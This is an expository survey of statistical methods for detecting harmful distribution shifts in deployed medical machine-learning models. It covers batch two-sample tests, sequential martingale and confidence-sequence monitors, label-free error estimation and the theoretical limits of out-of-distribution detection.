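One in ten ordinary photographs gets a conformal p-value of 0.1 or less, so a single p-value of 0.1 means little. Nine photographs in a row with p-values of 0.1 would be very strange, but a clinic that flags p-values of 0.05 or less would flag none of them. Some shifts therefore show only in aggregate, because each case is ordinary but one kind of case arrives too often.

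Suppose half the reference photographs come from an old camera and half from a new one, and a clinic owns only the new one. None of the clinic's photographs is unusual on its own, but if they had the same mix as the reference set, 20 in a row would all come from the new camera only about once in a million times. A batch test can detect this change without knowing which camera took which picture, as long as the two cameras' pictures differ consistently.

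Batch methods are two-sample tests. They compute one number for how much the new cases differ from the reference cases, and raise an alarm if a difference at least that large would occur in, say, 5% or fewer of comparisons between two sets from the same distribution.

### Training a classifier to tell old scans from new

The classifier two-sample test compares reference images with new ones by training a classifier to tell them apart. Koch and colleagues train a network on part of each set and measure how well it does on the rest. Testing on held-out images is essential because a large network can memorize its training images and would separate them even if nothing had changed.

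Suppose the classifier is right on 56% of 500 held-out scans, of which 250 are old and 250 are new. If the two sets came from the same distribution, it could only guess, so its expected accuracy would be 50%. The standard error is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 500) = 0.0224, or 2.24 percentage points

and the result lies (56 − 50)/2.24 ≈ 2.7 standard errors above chance. Guessing would do this well only about four times in 1,000, so the test raises an alarm. The classifier is still wrong about 44% of the scans and would be useless for judging any one of them.

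With 100 held-out scans, 56% accuracy would be only 1.2 standard errors above chance, which is too little to raise an alarm. If the shift were weaker and the classifier's accuracy were only 53%, it would take 2,000 held-out scans to give evidence as strong as 56% on 500.

Koch and colleagues use a slightly different statistic, the classifier's average logit on the reference images minus its average logit on the new ones, which also takes into account how confident the classifier is. The test needs no diagnoses, but it needs enough new images to train a network, so a hospital cannot run it in its first days with a product. It also reacts to any consistent difference between the two sets of images. If a software update starts printing the date in the corner of every scan, the classifier can reach 100% accuracy while the primary model works as well as before.

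### Maximum mean discrepancy

The logit statistic compares the average of one learned function over two sets. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) takes the largest such difference over a whole family of functions:

MMD = max_f (average of f over the reference distribution − average of f over the new distribution)

Without a limit on f the difference could grow forever, so the family contains only functions up to a fixed size. A kernel k(x, y), which measures the similarity of two cases, defines the family. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, which equals 1 for identical cases and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The kernel also removes the need to search for f. With m reference cases x and m new cases y, the estimate of the squared discrepancy is

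MMD² ≈ 1/(m(m − 1)) × Σ_{i≠j} [k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − k(xᵢ, yⱼ) − k(yᵢ, xⱼ)]

This is the sum of the average similarities within each set, minus twice the average similarity between the sets. If reference scans have an average similarity of 0.60 to each other, new scans 0.64 to each other, and a reference scan and a new one 0.58, the result is 0.60 + 0.64 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.08. With a Gaussian kernel, the true value is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so given enough data, the test can detect a change in spread even if the means are unchanged.

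Comparing raw images directly works poorly, so Koch and colleagues train a network to extract features that make the discrepancy as large as possible, and again test on held-out images. Computing the discrepancy requires a sum over pairs of images, which takes so much memory that they had to shrink the images from 512 pixels across to 96. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) avoids the sum over pairs with an approximation that converts each case into 256 random features chosen to mimic the kernel, then compares the two sets' averages.

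To interpret a value of 0.08, the hospital needs to know what values chance alone would produce. A permutation test estimates this by pooling the cases, repeatedly dividing them at random into two new sets and recomputing the statistic each time. Badea and colleagues do this 999 times with 200 cases in each set. If b of the random divisions give a value at least as large as the original division did, the p-value is (1 + b)/1,000. A permutation test also sets the threshold for the classifier's logit statistic.

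### Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the model's outputs

A simpler approach ignores the images and compares the primary model's outputs. Koch and colleagues' model gives each retinal photograph five probabilities, one for each grade of eye disease. For grade c, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is

t_c = max_s |F_c(s) − G_c(s)|

where F_c(s) is the share of reference photographs with a probability of s or less for that grade, and G_c(s) is the same share among new photographs. If 70% of reference photographs and 60% of new ones have a probability of severe disease of at most 0.1, and the gap is nowhere wider, the statistic is 0.10.

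With 500 photographs in each set, chance produces a gap above about 0.086 in 5% of tests, so a gap of 0.10 would raise an alarm in a single test at that level. Five grades require five tests, and if these were independent, at least one would raise a false alarm 23% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each test raises an alarm only if its p-value is 1% or less. The gap must then exceed about 0.103, and 0.10 is no longer enough. Koch and colleagues suspect that this stricter threshold is partly why the method missed shifts that the classifier test found.

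These tests need no training on new data, and a hospital can run them on a closed product that outputs probabilities. However, they use an internal score and can detect only shifts that change the model's outputs. Badea and colleagues built an artificial shift that changed a chest X-ray model's hidden features but none of its outputs, and only the test on hidden features detected it. The output test correctly raised no alarm, since no prediction had changed.

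### Why a monthly test is not a monitor

A two-sample test's stated false-alarm rate applies only to a single use. A hospital that runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate every month has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year without any shift. Testing after every case raises that chance further. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated a standard confidence bound with a permitted error rate of 10%. The bound's error rate stayed within 10% when they checked it once, but soon exceeded 10% when they rechecked it as data arrived.

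The hospital could divide its allowed 5% chance of a false alarm among all future tests, for example in proportion to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The first test then gets about 3%, the second 0.8% and the tenth 0.03%, so detecting a shift that begins late takes much stronger evidence. This method loses statistical power because it ignores that consecutive tests share most of their data. Sequential methods avoid this loss by accumulating evidence from case to case.

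Control charts, which come from factory quality control, are the oldest of these. A chart plots a statistic over time with limits for its normal range. The simplest kind, the Shewhart chart, judges each value separately and suits isolated errors. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small deviations:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k)

Here z_t is the new value in standard deviations from its usual mean, and k is an allowance for ordinary noise. Suppose k is 0.5 and the alarm sounds when S reaches 5. If the mean rises by one standard deviation, S gains 0.5 per case on average, so the alarm sounds after about ten cases. Without a shift, the allowance pulls S back towards zero, and if the values are independent and Gaussian, a false alarm occurs about once in 900 cases. An exponentially weighted moving average chart does a similar job by giving recent values more weight than old ones. Hotelling's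 T² monitors several variables at once, using the Mahalanobis distance.

The changes a chart can detect depend on what the hospital plots. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* describes a simulated model that predicts blood pressure from current blood pressure and heart rate, with one chart for each input and one for the prediction errors. At patient 30, the average blood pressure shifts slightly and the relation between inputs and outcome shifts more. The alarm comes at patient 35. Of these charts, only the error chart can detect a change in that relation. Standard charts rely on a known normal mean and variance, and with many inputs they can raise too many false alarms or miss real changes. Seasonal illness also moves the mean, so the hospital may have to predict each value from the season and chart the difference.

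### A bet against the status quo

Conformal test martingales assume exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the cases is equally likely, which is a weaker assumption than a known mean. The detector ranks each new case against all earlier ones to compute a p-value. Under exchangeability, these p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1.

Imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets, before each case, that its p-value will be low. In Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, the gambler's money is multiplied after each case by

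h(p) = 1 + ε(p − 0.5)

where ε is −1 for a bet on low p-values, +1 for a bet on high ones and 0 for no bet. With ε = −1, a p-value of 0.1 multiplies the money by 1.4 and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. Over evenly spread p-values the factor averages 1, so the game is fair. The gambler may change the bet at any time on the basis of past p-values, and can split the money among several bets.

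The alarm sounds when the money reaches 20. Nine p-values of 0.1 in a row are enough, because 1.4⁹ is about 20.7. If the cases are exchangeable, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, or 5%, a result called Ville's inequality. It holds because if more than 5% of gamblers reached 20, they could all stop there, and the average gambler would finish with more than the 1 unit they started with, which is impossible in a fair game. The 5% limit applies over the detector's whole lifetime, however often the hospital checks it.

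A hospital may prefer faster detection even if it brings an occasional false alarm. In the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, a new gambler joins with 1 unit at every case, and the alarm sounds when all the gamblers' combined money reaches a limit c. The average wait for a false alarm is at least c cases. If c is 20,000 and the detector checks 200 photographs a day, the average wait is at least 100 days.

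Both guarantees fail if something harmless makes the cases non-exchangeable. In *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components*, Cai and Koutsoukos (2022) point out that martingale tests do not apply directly to images from a car's camera, because each frame resembles the one before. They instead generate several variants of the current image with an autoencoder, or combine scores over a short sliding window. Hospital data have similar patterns, such as repeated scans of one patient or a different mix of patients at weekends.

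Because each case is ranked against all earlier ones, shifted cases also enter the comparison set. Later shifted cases then look normal, and the martingale starts to shrink. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated a shift that reduced a classifier's accuracy by more than 10%. When the shifted cases came from the start, there were no normal cases to compare them with, and the martingale did not grow. When 100 normal cases came first, only a small fraction of 50 runs raised an alarm. Slow drifts were also hard to detect, and the martingale behaved similarly whether they were harmful or not, even though the p-values came from the classifier's errors.

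### Tracking the error rate itself

Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore test for harm directly. The hospital chooses a loss, such as 1 for a wrong diagnosis and 0 for a right one, and a tolerance ε for how much worse the average loss may become. The method then takes three steps:

1. From labelled reference cases, compute an upper bound U on the model's normal error rate.
2. After each new labelled case, compute a lower bound L_t on the average error rate since deployment.
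3. Raise an alarm when L_t > U + ε.

The lower bound comes from a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that all hold at once with a chosen probability. If U and the sequence each fail with probability at most 2.5%, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The proof requires independent cases and a loss with a fixed maximum. The test can detect any kind of shift that raises the error rate, including covariate shift, label shift and concept drift.

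In a test on handwritten digits, moving the digit slightly consistently triggered the alarm, but blurring the image or adding a zigzag did not consistently do so. The network had learned from centred digits. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that people would arguably see moving the digit as the least serious of these changes, so how odd an input looks can be a poor guide to how harmful it is.

This test can be slow to detect a change. Suppose the normal error rate is 10%, the statistical margin in U is 2.5 points and the tolerance is 5 points, so the lower bound L_t must pass 17.5%. A model works normally for 1,000 cases, and then a new treatment raises its error rate to 30%. The average error rate since deployment takes another 600 cases to reach 17.5%, and L_t takes longer. One remedy is to start a new test at every case and raise an alarm when any of the tests does. This limits how often false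 alarms occur, but no longer limits the chance of ever having one. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) proposes a related scheme for detecting when a change occurs, and its expected delay is shorter for larger increases in the error rate.

Concept drift can still go undetected if the labels are late or misleading. The outcome of a 30-day survival prediction takes 30 days to arrive, so *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests watching a quicker substitute, such as five-day survival. Treatment can also make labels misleading, which is a harder problem. When a model warns of dangerously low blood pressure, staff may give fluids that keep the pressure up, and the warning then counts as an error. A more useful model will therefore appear to deteriorate faster. A hospital could withhold the predictions for a random group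 of patients to get labels that the warnings haven't affected, but that raises ethical questions.

### Separating new patients from new disease

An alarm on the error rate does not identify the cause. Prinster and colleagues' system, WATCH, runs two martingales side by side. One detects covariate shift from the inputs alone. The other uses the primary model's errors, so it needs labels as the cases arrive.

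When the input martingale grows past a set level, WATCH tries to adapt before raising an alarm. It trains a classifier to estimate how much more or less common each type of case has become, and weights the reference cases accordingly. If half the reference patients were young and 80% of the new ones are, each young reference patient gets a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and each old one 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. A new patient's p-value is then the share of total weight, rather than the share of cases, with errors at least as large as that patient's.

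Prinster and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from a patient's age. A moderate shift towards younger patients changes the weights and causes no alarm. If the patients are much older than any in the reference set, no weighting of that set can represent them, and both martingales grow. If a new microbe makes sepsis more common in children, only the error martingale grows, and WATCH attributes the alarm to concept drift. The rule can mislead when both changes happen together. If a new microbe arrived along with much older patients, both martingales would grow, and WATCH would attribute the alarm to age.

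The usual 1-in-c limit on false alarms holds if the relation between input and label is unchanged and the estimated weights are correct. Prinster and colleagues later found that their original theorem also needed a condition called bag sufficiency, under which a new case may depend on which cases came earlier but not on their order. They published a counterexample with three observations. The condition holds in the setting they tested, so their experimental results remain valid.

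In those experiments, WATCH was faster by the widest margin under the stricter guarantee. On medical-spending data, with a 1% limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm, WATCH detected concept drift after an average of 116 cases, compared with 537 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's method. When both methods instead had to average at least 20,000 cases between false alarms, WATCH took 102 cases and the other method took 111. Under that looser guarantee, WATCH was also faster on superconductor data, at 143 cases compared with 193, and about equally fast on bicycle-rental data.

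### Estimating errors without labels

Many hospitals get labels too late, or for too few patients, to use any of these methods. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model to predict the size of the primary model's error from the input. Its predictions are often poor, so they use it only to separate cases with likely high errors from the rest. On labelled reference cases, they search for cut-offs that select as many high-error cases as possible while keeping the share of selected cases that are wrongly selected below 20%. After deployment, they track the share of all cases that are selected.

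Suppose the estimator selects 100 of 1,000 reference cases, and 80 of them have high errors. The other 20 are false selections, which make up 2% of all cases. If the selected share later rises from 10% to 18%, the method subtracts the 2% to estimate that at least 16% of cases now have high errors, compared with the 8% correctly selected in the reference set. The real method also subtracts statistical margins, using the same kind of confidence sequence as Podkopaev and Ramdas.

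The inference assumes that false selections stay at or below 2% of cases. A new scanner with grainier images could violate this assumption. If the estimator treats grain as a sign of difficulty but the primary model still performs well, all eight extra points may be false selections, which would make the alarm false. Amoukou and colleagues found that the assumption held only about half the time in their own data, though violations were often smaller than one percentage point.

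On tables of data with artificial shifts, the method found 83% of the shifts that it would have found with the true errors, and 11% of its alarms were false. Using the estimated errors directly found 67% of those shifts, and 41% of the alarms were false. On US census data, with models moved between states and years, the method found only 48% of harmful shifts, but just 2% of its alarms were false. Detectron, which was tested for comparison, trains new classifiers to agree with the primary model on old data and disagree with it on new data. On the largest batches, Detectron found 98% of harmful shifts and the method found 74%, but 60% of Detectron's alarms were false, compared with 4% of the method's. New classifiers can often learn to disagree with the primary model even when it is perfectly right.

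Other methods estimate accuracy itself. The simplest averages the primary model's confidence. If the model is well calibrated, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, an average confidence of 85% on this month's cases implies an accuracy of about 85%. Another method uses labelled data to pick a confidence cut-off such that the share of cases above it matches the known accuracy. The share of new cases above that cut-off is then the accuracy estimate. Both methods assume that confidence relates to correctness as it did in the reference data. According to Badea and colleagues, this assumption can fail when a shift changes either the confidence or the errors without changing the other.

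Concept drift can cause the second failure. If a new drug halves mortality but leaves patients' laboratory values unchanged, everything computed from those values keeps the same distribution, including the selected share and the average confidence. Neither method can then raise an alarm except by chance. The false-alarm guarantee of Amoukou and colleagues still holds, because it does not cover missed shifts.

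*Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) points out that a detector without labels can find more than covariate shift under further assumptions. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020), for example, assumes that a disease looks the same as before and only its prevalence changes. A model with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% calls 17% of patients positive at a prevalence of 10%, and 24% at a prevalence of 20%. Under that assumption, a rise from 17% to 24% implies that the disease has become twice as common. But the model would also call 24% positive if prevalence stayed at 10% and a new scanner raised the false-positive rate from 10% to about 18%, and without labels, the count of positives cannot distinguish the two explanations.

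### Adding a few true labels

A 2026 method uses a small number of labels to correct a large number of guesses. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, have another model label the unlabelled cases and count the primary model's errors against those synthetic labels. They then measure how far this count is off on the cases with true labels. In its simplest form,

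estimated error = synthetic error on unlabelled cases + (true error − synthetic error) on labelled cases

Suppose the error rate measured against synthetic labels is 14% on 1,500 unlabelled cases. On 100 labelled cases, it is 17% against synthetic labels and 20% against true labels. The corrected estimate is then 14 + (20 − 17) = 17%. Bad synthetic labels make the estimate noisier but do not bias it, so the false-alarm guarantee requires no assumption about their quality. It does require true labels from a representative sample, which a clinic that biopsies only suspicious moles would not have.

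This new method can detect concept drift because it keeps receiving true labels. In an image test with gradually increasing noise, one labelled and 15 unlabelled images arrived at each step, and the permitted chance of a false alarm was 25%. The true error passed the limit at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a method using only the labelled images raised one at about step 800. A label-free monitor from 2025 raised none during the test.

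## Theory of what a detector can know

Most detectors learn from ordinary cases and must then recognize cases from other, unspecified distributions. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that no method can guarantee better-than-chance detection without assumptions about which of those distributions matter.

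Any anomaly detector will fail on some distribution shifts. Suppose a clinic receives only cases from the half of the training population with the lower anomaly scores, perhaps because its camera takes unusually clean pictures. These cases follow a different distribution from the training data, so they are OOD, but the detector usually scores them as less anomalous than the training cases, and its AUROC is 0.25.

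*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proves that when different cases share the same score, several distinct populations can produce exactly the same distribution of scores as the training data. Suppose the training photographs form a round cloud in two features, and the score is the distance from the cloud's centre. A faulty camera might move every photograph to the right-hand side of the cloud without changing its distance from the centre. No threshold or batch test on the scores could detect the fault, but a batch test on the two features would find it easily.

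### When detection is learnable

Guarantees become possible once a developer rules out some of the alternatives. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) identifies which restrictions are enough. An earlier version, *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), won an Outstanding Paper award at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The problem is closely related to learning from positive examples only, which theorists have studied since 1987, according to *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (2026).

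For a detector that only accepts or flags, the quantity to minimize is

error = (1 − α) × (share of ordinary cases flagged) + α × (share of OOD cases accepted)

where α is the share of OOD cases in deployment. The developer chooses a family of possible detectors and a set of possible pairs of distributions, one ordinary and one OOD. An algorithm then gets n ordinary cases and picks a detector from the family. Detection is learnable if the algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest error in the family as n grows, at a speed that holds for every pair in the set. Nobody knows α in advance, so this must also hold for every α.

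Overlap between the two distributions makes this impossible. Suppose 20% of ordinary photographs and 50% of OOD ones show a mole under thick hair, the hairy photographs all look alike, and the rest are easy to sort. The detector must either accept all hairy photographs or flag them all:

| Share of OOD photographs, α | Error if it accepts them | Error if it flags them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 18% |
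| 50% | 25% | 10% |

The right choice depends on α, but the training data are the same in both rows, so any algorithm chooses wrongly for one of them. AUROC does not depend on α, yet Fang and colleagues prove a similar result for it, because the best ranking of inputs depends on the OOD distribution.

Detection can also be unlearnable when ordinary and OOD cases do not overlap. Fang and colleagues had conjectured that detection is learnable if the family of detectors contains a perfect one and is simple enough for ordinary supervised learning. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, disproved this with a family in which each detector accepts every number between 0 and 1 except one. The OOD cases all sit at that exception, and an algorithm cannot locate it from ordinary cases. They also proved that every algorithm has an expected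 error of at least α(1 − α) on some pair of distributions that do not overlap, where α is the share of cases that are OOD. When α is 10%, this minimum is 9%, only slightly below the 10% error of a detector that never flags anything.

A gap between the distributions does help. If every OOD case lies more than a known distance τ from every ordinary one, a detector can accept everything within τ of a training case and never accept an OOD case. With more training cases, the accepted region grows to cover nearly all the ordinary data. A nearest-neighbour score works similarly, and Fang and colleagues show that the nearest-neighbour detector of Sun and colleagues is learnable in this sense when the inputs lie in a bounded region.

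Garov and Chaudhuri distinguish two kinds of success for a detector. In the weaker kind, the detector eventually becomes accurate, but nobody can say in advance how many cases it will need.

| Assumption | Does the detector eventually succeed? | Is there a number of cases that is always enough? |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | Not always | Not always |
| A gap of known width | Yes | Yes, if the ordinary data have a known maximum spread |
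| No overlap, and one density changes smoothly | Yes | Yes, if the ordinary data have a known maximum spread |
| No overlap, and ordinary data fill a convex region | Not always, with two or more features | Not always |
| The same, and ordinary data have a density | Yes | Not always |

A smooth OOD density has almost the same effect as a gap between ordinary and OOD cases, because a density that fades out gradually leaves few OOD cases right beside ordinary ones. If the ordinary cases occupy a convex region, which has no dents or holes, the detector can safely accept everything between its training cases. This helps little if most ordinary cases lie on a circle, because the shape spanned by any finite number of them misses almost all the rest of the circle. Requiring the ordinary cases to have a density excludes such data.

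In the worst case, a detector may need an enormous number of examples. If each feature ranges over ten times the width of the gap, a grid of cells one gap wide has 10 cells for one feature and 10 billion for ten features, and the detector could need examples from most of them. Real data probably fill far less of the space. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well in practice because real distributions and benchmarks have helpful properties like this.

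### What density leaves out

By Bayes' rule, the odds that a case is OOD are

[p(x | OOD) / p(x)] × [α / (1 − α)]

where p(x) is the density of the training data. A density score uses only p(x), the denominator of the first fraction. Two cases with the same p(x) can have very different odds, because p(x | OOD) may be high for one and low for the other.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give an example with a single feature. The training data follow N(0,1), a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the OOD data follow N(2,1). Dividing the two densities gives

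p(x | OOD) / p(x) = exp(2x − 2)

Cases at 2 and −2 have the same training density, about 0.054, so a density score rates them as equally unusual. But the ratio of OOD density to training density is 7.4 at 2 and 0.0025 at −2. If 1% of cases are OOD, a case at 2 has a 7% chance of being OOD, and a case at −2 has a chance of about 1 in 40,000.

The density score has an AUROC of 0.855 here, whereas ranking cases by x gives 0.921. If a developer models the training data as a Gaussian with variance 1 and an adjustable mean, a mean of 0 fits perfectly. As the developer moves the mean towards minus infinity, the fit gets worse, but the ranking by density approaches the ranking by x. Detection of this OOD population is therefore best in the limit where the model fits the training data worst.

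Density gives the right ranking if p(x | OOD) is the same for every x, because the ratio then depends on p(x) alone. Using density therefore means assuming that anomalies are spread evenly over all possible inputs. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) shows that a perfect density model ranks cases in the same order as a perfect classifier trained to separate the training data from uniform noise. In photographs, uniform noise looks like television static, and learning to distinguish skin from static is poor preparation for distinguishing clean skin from inked skin.

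### Density changes with the units

Density also depends on the scale used to record the data. Suppose a model learns the distribution of C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation. The density is 0.10 at a value of 1 and 0.01 at a value of 20, so a patient at 20 looks ten times as unusual as a patient at 1. Another hospital records the natural logarithm of the same measurement. The density on that scale is x · p(x), where p(x) is the density on the original scale. This gives 0.10 for the first patient and 0.20 for the second, so the patient at 1 now looks twice as unusual, even though both scales contain the same information.

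Le Lan and Dinh (2020) prove in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that, for almost any ranking of cases, some reversible transformation of the data makes their densities follow that ranking. They also show that a transformation can swap the densities of a chosen normal case and a chosen anomaly while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Better training cannot fix this, because the proofs already assume a perfect density model.

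One of their examples is a picture of 15,625 pixels. Nearly all are shades of black, and about one in a thousand is white. The range of black shades has a thousand times the volume of the range of white shades, so the two have equal density. A density score therefore flags a dark grey that hardly anyone would notice, but none of the white pixels.

The ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x) does not have this problem. Switching to logarithms multiplies both densities by the same x, which cancels.

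The level of detail a model captures also affects which inputs it rates as unusual. Li and colleagues imagine training data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If there are as many dogs as cats, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed, so a model that captures breeds rates a typical dog as 100 times more unusual than a typical cat. A developer who wants to detect other animals should model only "dog" and "cat", but that requires deciding beforehand which differences matter.

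### The house-number paradox

Researchers found the problem in experiments before they had much of this theory. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained flows and two other kinds of density model on small photographs of objects such as dogs, trucks and horses. The models gave pictures of house numbers a higher likelihood than the object photographs. The paper prompted several competing explanations.

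One explanation is that pictures of house numbers are simpler. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that the effect occurs particularly when the new data are simpler than the training data. Suppose a model predicts each colour value from its neighbours, and typically gives the correct value a probability of 1/4 in a plain picture and 1/16 in a busy one. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so the plain picture's log-likelihood is higher by 3,072 × log 4, or about 4,260, whatever the picture shows. Flows are prone to this because, according to work cited in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024), their architecture concentrates on fine local detail and correlations between pixels.

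*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick et al., 2019) proposed another explanation, that a point can have high density and still be atypical. With 512 independent features, each following N(0,1), the density is highest where every feature is zero. But the squared distance from that point averages 512 with a standard deviation of 32, so practically no case comes near it. Probability is density times volume, and there is very little volume near the centre. Ordinary cases lie in a thin shell around it, called the typical set. A detector that scores images by density would therefore rate an image with exactly average features as the most ordinary of all, although no ordinary image looks like it.

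Their test therefore flags inputs whose log-likelihood is unusually high or unusually low. It caught the OOD images in several of the difficult cases from the earlier paper. But as Li and colleagues point out, typicality depends on what the developer measures. An input with all 512 features equal to 1 has a squared distance of exactly 512, which is typical. The average of its features is 1, about 23 standard deviations from the usual value of zero. A detector that checked averages would flag this input and accept the input at the centre.

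Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath reject the typical-set explanation and blame errors in the density models. If object photographs never look like house numbers, then an image of a house number has zero density under the true distribution of object photographs, and a model that assigns it a high density is wrong. Le Lan and Dinh reply that it is risky to assume the two kinds of image don't overlap, because adding even slight Gaussian noise to the images makes every density positive everywhere.

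If model error were the whole explanation, better density models should be better detectors. Li and colleagues tested this with flows of different sizes trained on celebrity faces. The worst-fitting flows detected other photographs poorly, but AUROC eventually fell as the fit kept improving. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) still lists typicality, estimation error and low-level features as rival explanations.

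Likelihood-based repairs are also hard to judge. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) found that a simple test of correlations between pixels can often separate the two image sets in common benchmarks. A repaired detector may therefore do well on these benchmarks without using the content of the images. The paradox may be less of a concern for tables of patient data, since *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) starts from the premise that it is rare in tabular data.

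### The wrong questions

Li and colleagues mainly criticize the large family of detectors that use an ordinary classifier. Feature-based scores measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training data, while uncertainty-based scores measure how unsure the classifier is about which label to choose. Neither quantity is the probability that the input comes from a different distribution, and Li and colleagues argue that no adjustment to the scores can fix this.

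In one experiment, a network trained to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks reached 95% accuracy and was then tested on images of dogs. Training had not required the network to learn what separates dogs from cats, and the dogs' features fell almost entirely among the cats'. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance.

A second experiment measured how much of the problem lies in the features and how much in the distance formula. Li and colleagues took four classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes. For each, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from labelled examples of both ordinary and OOD features. A real detector would not have those OOD examples. Even the oracle could not cleanly separate the harder OOD sets. A Mahalanobis distance without access to OOD data did worse than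 the oracle. Li and colleagues call the oracle's remaining error irreducible, which is slightly too strong, because a linear classifier can draw only a flat boundary and a curved one might do better.

Much of that difference came from irrelevant features. When Li and colleagues used the OOD images to choose which directions in feature space to keep, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. The directions that worked best for one OOD set made detection worse on others, so a developer could not have chosen them in advance.

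Uncertainty scores did no better, and at the usual threshold the maximum softmax probability missed an average of 66.5% of OOD images across 14 classifiers and three OOD sets. The energy score and two others also missed over 60% on average. Results for individual combinations of classifier, score and OOD set ranged from 30.7% to 85.5%. Classifiers are also unsure about ordinary photographs that show several objects, because several labels are defensible. The scores separated these photographs from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

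Outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to give low-confidence predictions on a set of outliers, improved the detection of most new classes but not of handwritten digits. It also reduced the classifier's accuracy by more than 10% on images of familiar classes altered by covariate shift, such as blurring, because the training lowered its confidence on images it could otherwise have labelled correctly.

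The field's poor record is partly due to faulty tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found that one widely used near-OOD benchmark included a class from the training data in its OOD set. Correcting this raised AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper still finds a gap between detectors that learn only from ordinary data and an oracle, similar to the one Li and colleagues measured.

### What carries over to external detectors

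The argument about uncertainty does not apply to an external detector that never predicts a diagnosis. Outlier exposure also does not reduce the primary model's accuracy if the developer trains a separate detector on the outliers and does not retrain the primary model on them.

The argument about features applies to any detector that uses an encoder, but the outcome depends on what the encoder learned to distinguish. An encoder trained on many animals could probably detect the dogs that the cat classifier could not. Li and colleagues found that pretraining on more varied data generally helps, though improvement is slow on hard tasks. Even with their largest encoder, trained on internet-scale data, the oracle had an error of over 5% on a near-OOD set. A broader encoder may also have more features unrelated to the primary model's task, and changes in those would raise alarms too.

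External detectors are often density models, so the criticism of density models applies to them in full. Li and colleagues gradually replaced the measured covariance matrix in the Gaussian model behind the Mahalanobis distance with one that treats all features as equally variable and uncorrelated. The model fit the training data steadily worse, yet its detection of a near-OOD set improved throughout. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet often accurately reconstructed noisy pictures of textures it had never trained on, so reconstruction error gave little sign that they were unfamiliar. The same model detected photographs of plants and animals reasonably well.

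As ordinary training data accumulate, the plausible models make increasingly similar predictions, and Li and colleagues found that uncertainty about a classifier's weights then became less useful for detection. The networks in an ensemble like the one that checked the brain-bleed product might therefore give similar predictions for a strange scan only because each was trained on a lot of data.

### How far the repairs go

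Restricting the alternatives works if the out-of-distribution data actually satisfy the restriction. There is probably a wide gap between retinal photographs and chest X-rays sent by mistake to a retinal program. In the retinal clinic with an unusual mix of patients, there is no gap, because each new image resembles some in the training set. Fang and colleagues say that some near-OOD tasks may involve overlap, and leave open when such tasks are feasible. A hospital cannot check for a gap using its training data alone, because it has not yet received the cases that would lie on the other side.

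Likelihood ratios estimate the quantity needed for Bayes' rule, but the developer has to supply p(x | OOD). If the developer in the Gaussian example expects anomalies around 2 but they appear around −2, the ratio's AUROC falls from 0.921 to 0.079, far below chance, while the AUROC of plain density stays at 0.855. If anomalies are equally likely on either side, the correct ratio ranks cases by their distance from zero, as density does, so not knowing the direction lowers the AUROC from 0.921 to 0.855. Other repairs correct the likelihood for the complexity of the image or compare several models. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) notes that all these methods still base each decision on one or a few numbers, so different populations can get the same scores.

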